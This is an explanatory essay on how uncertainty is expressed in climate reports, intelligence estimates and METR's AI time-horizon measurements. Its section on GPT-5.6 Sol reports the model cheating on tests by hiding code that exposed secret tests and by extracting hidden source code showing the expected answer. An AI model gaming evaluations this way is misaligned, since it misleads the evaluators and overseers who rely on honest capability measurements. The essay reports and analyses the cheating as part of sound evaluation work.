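The likelihood scale assigns each term a range of probabilities. "Likely" means a 66–100% chance, "very likely" 90–100%, and "virtually certain" 99–100%. "About as likely as not" means 33–66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The range for "likely" includes the ranges for the two stronger terms, so an author who writes "likely" strictly claims only that the chance is at least 66%. Most readers will assume that the author would have used a stronger term if the evidence allowed it.

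The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, and does not express a probability. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the level of agreement as low, medium or high. More evidence and more agreement should raise confidence, but no formula converts the two ratings into a confidence level, and two teams could assign different levels to the same combination. Authors must therefore explain their reasoning in the chapter, which the guidance calls a traceable account.

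The second scale is needed because a probability near 50% can come from good evidence or from none. We know very well that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but someone who knows nothing about a question might also say "fifty-fifty". Under the guidance, authors should not use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, and should report the state of the evidence instead.

### One climate finding on both scales

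Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The IPCC's fifth assessment made three statements about it in 2013.

| Eventual warming | Likelihood | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1.5 and 4.5 °C | Likely | 66–100% | High |
| Below 1 °C | Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | High |
| Above 6 °C | Very unlikely | 0–10% | Medium |

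The report compared several lines of evidence, including measured warming, ancient climates and computer models. These agreed well enough on the range to support high confidence, but not on a single best value, so the report gave none. The likelihood word expressed the probability that the true value fell inside the range, and "likely" left up to a 34% chance that it fell outside.

A government planning sea defences would care most about the last row. It puts the chance of extreme warming at up to one in ten, and the medium confidence rating means that this figure rests on weaker grounds than the other two. The row also fits awkwardly with the guidance, which tells authors to have high or very high confidence before they assign a likelihood to an event. Other chapters had similar problems. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes that critics found the framework inconsistently applied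 in the fifth assessment, and that the distinctions between its scales remained unclear.

In 2021, the sixth assessment narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4 °C and gave a best estimate of 3 °C. The new range lies entirely within the old one, as a reader should hope when the earlier statement was cautious.

### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

American analysts took up this problem much earlier, after a misunderstanding about Yugoslavia. In March 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint assessment of the US intelligence agencies, called a Soviet-backed attack on the country that year "a serious possibility". Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The answer jolted the official, because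 he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

Kent then asked his colleagues on the board what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20. They had argued over the text for weeks and all agreed to the wording without noticing that they disagreed about the odds it was meant to convey.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of odds. They first tried to attach a number to each of eleven phrases, but soon saw that the evidence could never justify such fine distinctions. Their second table had five bands, from "almost certainly not" (about 7%) to "almost certain" (about 93%). Kent also wanted to reserve "possible", without modifiers like "serious" or "distinct", for events whose odds nobody could estimate.

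Some colleagues thought the table gave language a bogus precision. Kent called them "poets" and his own side "mathematicians", but admitted that the poets had one good argument, which was that many readers think like poets too and will miss a carefully calibrated meaning. He gave up on getting the agencies to adopt a fixed vocabulary. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and its closest equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions.

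*If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried adding a percentage to their judgements in 1976, along with a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources. The agency surveyed 750 readers, and 128 (17%) replied. Most liked the percentages and said these increased their confidence in the judgements, but few liked the letters. Readers who liked the percentages may have been more likely to reply. The agency dropped the letters and kept the percentages for at least another year. Marchio thinks the practice faded mainly because the officials who had pushed for it left.

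### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, as the Bush administration argued for war, senators asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq*, the intelligence agencies wrote it in three weeks and delivered it ten days before Congress voted on the use of force. The CIA also released an unclassified version, known as the white paper. The comparison below draws on the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, which reports the findings of a Senate investigation.

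| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes | "We judge that" Iraq has continued them | Iraq has continued them |
| Chemical production | "We assess that" Iraq has resumed it | Iraq has resumed it |
| Chemical stocks | Probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500, with "little specific information" | Probably a few hundred metric tons |
| Drones | Probably for biological weapons, but Air Force intelligence disagrees | No mention of the Air Force's dissent |

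Kent had listed "we believe" and "we estimate" as equivalents of "probable", and hoped that readers would take "we judge" in the same way. On his table, "probable" meant roughly 63% to 87%. If "we judge" meant something similar in the Iraq estimate, cutting it raised the stated chance that the programmes had continued from about three in four to certainty. The estimate never defined the phrase, so we can't tell whether it had that meaning.

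The white paper also omitted a box in the classified text that rated the agencies' confidence. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) notes that the agencies had expressed "low confidence" in their ability to assess when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons, or whether he would share them with al-Qaeda. Where whole agencies had dissented from a view, the white paper usually attributed it to "most analysts".

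Intelligence officials told Senate staff that they had removed "we" "purely for stylistic reasons", because the white paper would speak for the whole government. An editor could easily make that change without meaning to mislead anyone, and Hill thinks qualifications usually disappear this way. Style does not explain why someone added the words "potentially against the US Homeland" after a list of ways Iraq might deliver biological weapons. According to a committee aide, the officials in charge could not say who had added them.

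Senator Jay Rockefeller slightly overstated the pattern when he said the changes all pointed towards a more dangerous Iraq, because the white paper also omitted the upper figure of 500 tons for Iraq's chemical stocks and a claim that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents.

The classified estimate was itself badly wrong, so a faithful summary might not have prevented the mistake. The estimate stated without qualification that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons, and expressed "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes and expanding some of them. American forces found no stocks. *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (Kerr, 2004) reported the Senate committee's conclusion that the main judgements overstated the underlying reports or lacked support in them. Restoring every "we judge" to the white paper would have conveyed the analysts' doubts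 more accurately, but those doubts were still much too small.

The white paper's influence on the vote is also uncertain. Congress had received the classified estimate, with its dissents. On 8 September, weeks before either version appeared, Vice President Cheney had told a television audience that the government knew "with absolute certainty" that Iraq was buying equipment to enrich uranium. The caveats missing from the white paper mattered most to the public, who could not read the classified version.

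### Separating likelihood from confidence

In 2004 Congress required US intelligence agencies to express uncertainty properly, and a 2007 directive, ICD 203, made this a rule for analysts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, added a likelihood table in its *Analytic Standards* (2015), where "likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Analysts must also explain what causes their uncertainty and what would follow if their assumptions proved wrong. The director reapproved the standards in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

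The table below shows the strongest standard term that each system would allow for the same event.

| Chance of the event | Kent's table | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Almost certain | Almost certain | Very likely |
| 85% | Probable | Very likely | Likely |
| 60% | Chances about even | Likely | About as likely as not |
| 15% | No term | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| 3% | Almost certainly not | Almost no chance | Very unlikely |

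The intelligence agencies would describe a 60% chance as "likely", while the climate panel would describe it as "about as likely as not". Each scale is internally consistent, but a minister who reads both kinds of report would have to remember which one applies.

The IPCC often puts "(high confidence)" after a likelihood word, as in the statements on climate sensitivity. ICD 203, by contrast, forbids analysts from combining a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, because readers had found this confusing. Analysts should write that something will probably happen, and give their confidence and the reasons for it in a separate sentence.

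Putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences did not settle what confidence meant. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains intelligence staff, reports that the agencies defined the confidence levels differently and seemed to fall back on "moderate" for most reports. The paper also casts doubt on whether likelihood and confidence are independent. It gives the invented example of a report, held with low confidence, that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow, and calls it nonsensical. It is hard to see how poor sources could justify a 95% probability.

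Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser's *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015) uses the search for Osama bin Laden as its main case. In spring 2011, officials' estimates of the chance that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%, and President Obama found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a decision-maker can always reduce such a spread to one number. If three equally credible analysts say 40%, 60% and 95%, the working estimate is their average, 65%.

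On their account, a confidence rating is most useful when it shows how far new information might move the probability estimate. Suppose two reports each give a 60% chance that a fugitive is in a certain house, and an official will order a raid only above 80%. In the first case, a source will report tomorrow, and the analysts expect the news to move their estimate to either 95% or 5%. In the second, nothing they could learn this month would move it by more than a few points. The official should wait a day in the first case but would gain nothing by waiting in the second. A reader who saw only "60%" would miss this difference.

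In a 2018 study, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser separated three things people mean by confidence: the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information. They varied these in scenarios they gave to national security professionals and found that each affected the professionals' views of a decision differently. A reader given only the phrase "moderate confidence" cannot tell which of the three is moderate.

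### What readers think "very likely" means

Official definitions help only if readers use them, and experiments on climate reports suggest that most do not. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) asked 223 volunteers what probability each likelihood term conveyed in sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. Their answers differed significantly from the official ranges, even among people who could consult the guidelines as they read.

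In 2014, a much larger study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. In one sentence they interpreted, heatwaves and heavy rain were "very likely" to become more frequent, which officially means a chance above 90%. According to Fordham University, the vast majority took it to mean around 70%, and only a small minority answered within the official range.

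A reader who takes the term to mean 70% believes there is a 30% chance that the event won't happen, when the authors meant at most 10%. Readers made the opposite error with the negative terms, taking "very unlikely" events to be more probable than the authors intended, so their estimates were too close to 50% in both directions. Unlike the AAA grade, which suggested more certainty than its evidence supported, the IPCC's strongest words convey less certainty than its authors intend.

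Disbelief may explain some of this gap. A person who distrusts climate scientists might understand "very likely" and still answer 70%. *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, a 2012 study of American readers by Budescu and colleagues, found that interpretations varied with people's ideology and their views on climate change. Language and culture matter too. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the official meanings than British readers' were, and varied more from person to person.

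The best-tested remedy is to print the range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", which adds only a few characters per sentence. In the 2014 study, this brought readers' numbers closer to the official ones in every sample. For the most extreme words, it doubled the share of answers within the official range, but that share had been small, so many readers were still wrong. Printing the range also worked in the American study regardless of readers' politics. A table of definitions at the front of the report helped much less, presumably because readers have to remember it or turn back to it.

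A likelihood word may add little once a report gives the number. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021), David Mandel and Daniel Irwin compared words, numbers and the two together in an experiment with about 1,200 people. Both formats that included numbers produced better agreement between sender and receiver than words alone, and the combination did no better than numbers by themselves. An organisation that wants to keep its familiar vocabulary can still print both.

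Budescu (2016) presented these results at an IPCC meeting in Oslo and proposed that authors print a range with each likelihood word and narrow it when the data allow, for example "Likely (65%–75%)". He also suggested bands that better match ordinary usage. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues had built such bands by asking people what the words already meant to them, and found that readers understood these bands better than the official scales.

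The sixth assessment nevertheless kept the 2010 scales. The IPCC agreed on the outlines of its seventh assessment in February 2025, and that October it agreed on a plan for the authors' work in 2026, so the next reports could print the ranges in the text.

Unlike likelihood words, confidence ratings can't be clarified by printing a numeric range, because "medium confidence" doesn't correspond to one. A short reason might work instead, such as "medium confidence, because few studies cover the tropics". Without a reason, readers see only a grade, much like the investors in the audit game who misread a rating from 1 to 10. AI developers' reports often use risk words without giving either a range or a reason.

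### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials often worry that readers will ignore a report that admits doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues, tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read a fact about a topic such as immigration or global warming. Some saw a single figure, others saw a figure with a numerical range, and others were told in words that the figure was uncertain and might be higher or lower.

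Readers noticed the uncertainty whether it was given as a range or in words. Their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, mostly in response to the verbal statements. One likely reason is that a range limits the doubt. "Between 90,000 and 110,000" rules out 50,000, whereas "there is some uncertainty around this figure" leaves readers to imagine how wrong it might be. Writers who hedge vaguely to protect a report's credibility may therefore damage it more than if they printed the range.

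These experiments measured how much members of the public said they trusted a single fact. They did not test how a minister chooses between two advisers when one sounds surer. Giving precise figures might well help an adviser in that situation. In *Show Me the Numbers* (2014), Claudia Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer found that people take a precise estimate as a sign that the person giving it is confident. An adviser who says "1,016" may therefore seem surer than one who says "about 1,000", even if both are guessing.

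The same effect makes percentages risky. Several DIA analysts warned in 1976 that a figure could make a hunch look more exact than it was. A range reduces that risk. For example, an analyst who thinks the chance is about two in three can write "60–75%" instead of "67%".

Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Zeckhauser studied decisions rather than trust in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). They asked national security professionals to judge proposals for risky action, and gave some of them probabilities in numbers and others in words. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support the action and more open to gathering information first, contrary to critics' fears that numbers would make officials rash. When the participants estimated probabilities themselves, however, using numbers worsened overconfidence, especially among the least accurate. Numbers seem to make readers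 more careful, but the analysts who produce them need practice and a record of how often their 70% forecasts come true.

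## METR's time horizon for AI models

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Since March 2025 it has published a chart of the longest software tasks that leading models can do about half the time. Each model gets a single number in hours and minutes, called its time horizon. METR also gives a 95% confidence interval for that number, a numerical range that the climate panel's likelihood words usually lack.

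The chart has an unusually large audience for a technical measurement. The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying it for signs that progress is speeding up or slowing down, and AI companies competing for higher scores.

### How METR computes the number

METR first measures how long people take to complete a set of tasks. The current set has about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person from one second to more than 20 hours. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes one long task in which a programmer must process payments from different time zones and in different currencies without duplicating any. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and the recorded time for a human expert is 23 hours 37 minutes.

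METR times contractors who have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to very slow attempts. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an estimate.

An AI model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and METR scores each attempt as a success or failure. Models mostly succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a smooth S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results:

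chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

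Two models can have the same 50% horizon but very different reliability. The table shows two invented models, both with a horizon of four hours.

| Time a person needs | Success with a steep curve (b = 1) | Success with a shallow curve (b = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 30% |

The first model succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks, while the second reaches that rate only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter than the 50% ones. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR's March 2026 figures work out to a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

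To build the confidence interval, METR draws a random sample from its groups of similar tasks, then from the tasks in each group, then from the attempts at each task. It refits the curve to this sample, repeats the process many times and reports the middle 95% of the results. The interval therefore reflects both which tasks happened to be in the suite and chance variation between attempts. The interval calculated earlier for AISI's ten attempts on one network reflected only chance variation between attempts.

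### What the number does not mean

In a January 2026 METR note, one of the paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. The most common mistake is to think a five-hour horizon means that a model can work alone for five hours. The five hours refer to how long a task takes a person, and models usually finish the same task several times faster.

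A five-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a firm can hand a model any task shorter than five hours. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds more than 98% of the time, and METR can't measure reliability that high. The note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

Results for one kind of work also transfer badly to others. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen than for software tasks. Even within software, METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so the times it records for humans are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of someone who already knows the project.

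Some published descriptions get the measure wrong. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* correctly describes the fitted curve, but also states that a model's figure is based on the longest task it can complete. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that AI was getting "twice as good" every seven months. The doubling was in the length of the tasks, and METR warns in its note that doubling the horizon does not double how much work a firm can automate.

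### Claude Opus 4.5 and its interval

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Within that range, the model could fail more than half of two-hour tasks or succeed about half the time on tasks that take a programmer two and a half working days. In METR's note, the author wrote that he had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

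The interval extends further above the estimate than below it, because Opus 4.5 passed many of the hard tasks and METR had few harder ones to show where it would start failing. GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes also falls inside the interval, but that doesn't make the two models equal. Both attempted largely the same tasks, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals imply. Still, according to the note, it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

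Opus 4.6 followed about ten weeks later with a horizon of 12 hours and an interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that readers could find this interval by hovering over the model's dot on METR's page. David Rein of METR wrote on social media, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." A reader who saw a screenshot of the chart could easily miss both the interval and Rein's warning.

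In its earlier report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR put the range first, giving a horizon "between 75m and 350m" followed by the point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes in brackets. This order takes no extra work, and anyone who copies the sentence keeps the range unless they delete it. Experiments on climate and other factual statements suggest that readers lose little trust when given such ranges.

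### How much depends on a few tasks

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had been penalising steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the strongest models' horizons had been up to 20% too long. METR recorded the correction in the update log on its chart page and explained the mistake in a longer post, which also discussed other choices that could change the results.

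| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two either way (already in the interval) |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% shorter |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 40% shorter for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for other models |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% shorter, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |

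Excluding the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, lowered the time horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A group of five machine-learning tasks accounted for almost all of this drop of nearly five hours. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had always failed and Opus 4.6 always succeeded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at this type of problem.

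Results on easy tasks can also distort the estimate. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its record. The few real failures on those tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, and because the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, there was little data from long tasks to make it steeper.

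The correction was small compared with an interval whose top is more than twelve times its bottom. It mattered more as a reminder that the interval doesn't account for mistakes and choices in the analysis. METR handled it well by fixing the chart openly and then publishing the other weak points, including several that made its headline numbers look too high. Forecasters who follow METR closely kept up with the change, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, used the corrected figure in an essay two days later.

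Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also criticizes the human timings behind the measurement. It calls the group of people timed small and biased and many of the tasks contrived, and concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. METR's own analysis supports part of this criticism. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that researchers' estimates are even less accurate. But if Witkin means that the results are uninformative about progress, he goes too far, because noisy timings cannot easily explain why newer models keep solving tasks that older ones could not.

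### Forecasts built on the chart

Witkin reports that the AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will automate AI research, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of research on AI capabilities and risks.

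A forecast needs a starting point and a growth rate. If horizons double every seven months, starting from the top of Opus 4.5's interval rather than the bottom brings forward the date when they reach a month of human work by about two years, because the two ends are three and a half doublings apart. The growth rate is also in dispute. After METR extended its suite in January 2026, *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold (doubling every 7.6 months) before 2024. The post expected growth to slow again, but took the current pace as a sign that human-level AI might be about three years away.

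Assumptions about how growth will change can matter even more. The AI Futures Project's model has a setting for how much harder or easier each doubling becomes, and METR observes in its January note that changing it can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. METR has very little data for choosing this setting. Reporting only the resulting date hides the assumption, just as the budget forecasts Manski criticises hide theirs.

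In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) uses the numbers more carefully, changing her mind in response to them while passing METR's warnings on to her readers. In January she had predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40. When Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of 12 hours, she decided that her forecasts for software had been much too conservative. She also wrote that she did not take the figure literally, gave the full interval, and explained that there were few of the longest tasks and that the human times for them were often guesses.

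Coast FM's coverage was less measured, describing the February results as turning the mood from "feverish to panicked". MIT Technology Review later wrote that people often misread the chart because its measures are complex, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Marcus blames METR for some of the confusion. In 2025, he praised most of its original technical report but accused METR of dropping the report's careful qualifications in its blog and tweets. If he is right, some qualifications were lost before journalists reported the results.

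### "At least 16 hours"

METR added Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI also tested, to its chart on 8 May 2026. It reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

A lower bound was appropriate because METR had too few harder tasks to find the model's limit. Writers who cited the figure did not always present it as a lower bound. Marcus wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart was "up to sixteen hours now". One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* gave a flat 17 hours, but said that the benchmark had then run out. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gave roughly 16 hours and included METR's warning about noise.

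Marcus's main objection was that a 50% success rate is a low standard. He argued that Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart only at 50%, and that METR's tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He has a point about 80%, because METR's figure for the model at that level was about 4 hours, well inside the range of its tasks. But the 80% figure comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% figure, so it isn't a separate measurement. When METR tried other curves on earlier models, their 80% figures sometimes doubled. At 95% or above, METR doesn't have enough tasks to estimate a reliable horizon.

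METR also signals limits by leaving models out. Its chart page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon, and METR explains there that it publishes an estimate once it has one it can stand behind. This avoids spreading bad numbers, but METR also skips models because it lacks the staff, so readers can't tell whether METR distrusted a missing model's result or never ran the test.

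### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one case the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the task's secret tests. In another the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

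METR (2026) published what happened to the horizon under each way of scoring these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have shown where it starts to fail. Counting those attempts as successes raised the estimate far beyond the longest task in the suite. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, gives the most sensible-looking answer but may understate the model's skill, since a model that takes a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if it had to. METR wrote that it did not consider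 any of the numbers a robust measurement.

In assessing risk, METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It said it based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared privately. Readers therefore know that the judgment does not rest on the horizon, though outsiders can't check OpenAI's scores.

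The press repeated this warning more faithfully than the earlier ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gave the range from 11.3 to over 270 hours and called the figures barely usable. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) put the problem in its headline and explained that the horizon doesn't measure how long a model can run. R&D World printed all three values, with the interval up to 11,400 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the test to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

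METR had given journalists no single number to quote, which probably helped. Journalists can easily drop an interval that appears beside a point estimate, but they have to explain choosing one of three conflicting values. The comparison is imperfect, because a cheating model also makes a better story than a wide interval, and most of these outlets write for readers who already follow technology.

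### Why METR trusts the trend more than any one model's value

METR answers much of the criticism by saying that the individual values were never the main result. The January note names the long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, as one of the two most important numbers in the original paper. The other was a projection from that slope that models would reach a month of human work (167 hours) in 2030.

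A rough calculation shows why the slope is more robust. It assumes that the best model in early 2019 had a horizon of two seconds and compares that model with Opus 4.5, released 81 months later.

| Horizon of Opus 4.5 | Doublings since 2019 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour 49 minutes | 11.7 | 6.9 months |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 13.1 | 6.2 months |
| 20 hours 25 minutes | 15.2 | 5.3 months |

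An elevenfold uncertainty in the model's time horizon changes the doubling time by about a month and a half. METR fits its trend to many models, so an error in one of them affects the doubling time even less than in this calculation.

An outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reached a similar conclusion after adding the uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the intervals for individual models widened by 14%. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, whereas most of METR's own adjustments shortened them. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to better programmers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. This bias would grow with difficulty, so it could change the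 slope.

This defence applies to the long-run trend but not to the speed-up since 2024, which many forecasts depend on. Over a few months, the time horizon doubles too few times for the growth to outweigh the errors. Lee wrote in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR researcher Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in estimating their length could distort the growth measured in 2025.

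Equal steps on the chart may not be equal steps in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models covered most of that easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 had one of 40 minutes. The choice of scale may account for some of the rise in those years, but it does not explain later gains. Fithian recommends reading horizons together with plots that show how closely the time a task takes humans matches its difficulty for AI.

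### METR's position in late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's assessment of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. METR's staff asked them to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful.

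METR also graded these designs in words. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR could use none of their designs, and a reader who saw only the grade would think better of the models than one who also knew this. Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks like these, where success is hard to verify.

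Readers can now partly check METR's estimates against data from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This suggests a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours on OpenAI's own work, although METR had reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview that spring.

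Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates a much larger gap at 80% success. He puts the length of tasks that agents can do at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and estimates that projections based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times too long. Those projections use a separate capability index to extend METR's results to newer models, so the extension may account for part of the error. METR's human times also come from people new to the project, and Naam notes that an insider might be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applies, the remaining gap is three- or fourfold. A research manager deciding which work to hand over to agents would still learn more from OpenAI's success rates by type of task, such as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run its models, than from any single number of hours.

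## A benchmark called "Verified"

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks. From 2024 until early 2026, AI developers routinely reported the percentage their models solved as evidence of how well the models write software. Readers may ask what an unfamiliar measure like METR's time horizon means. They are less likely to ask about a percentage on a test called "Verified", because the name suggests that somebody has already checked the test.

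### What the reviewers checked

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of problems that users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects and that the projects had since fixed. An AI model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must change the code to solve the problem. Two groups of automated tests then run. Tests in one group failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they should show whether the model has solved the problem. Tests in the other group passed both before and after the fix, so they should show whether the model has broken anything else. The model is not shown the tests, and its code must pass all of them.

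The projects' programmers had written these tests to check their own fixes, and some of the tests reject other good solutions. One task is based on a report that a setting called "copy" has no effect. To pass, the model must add a warning in the exact words the programmers chose during a discussion it can't read.

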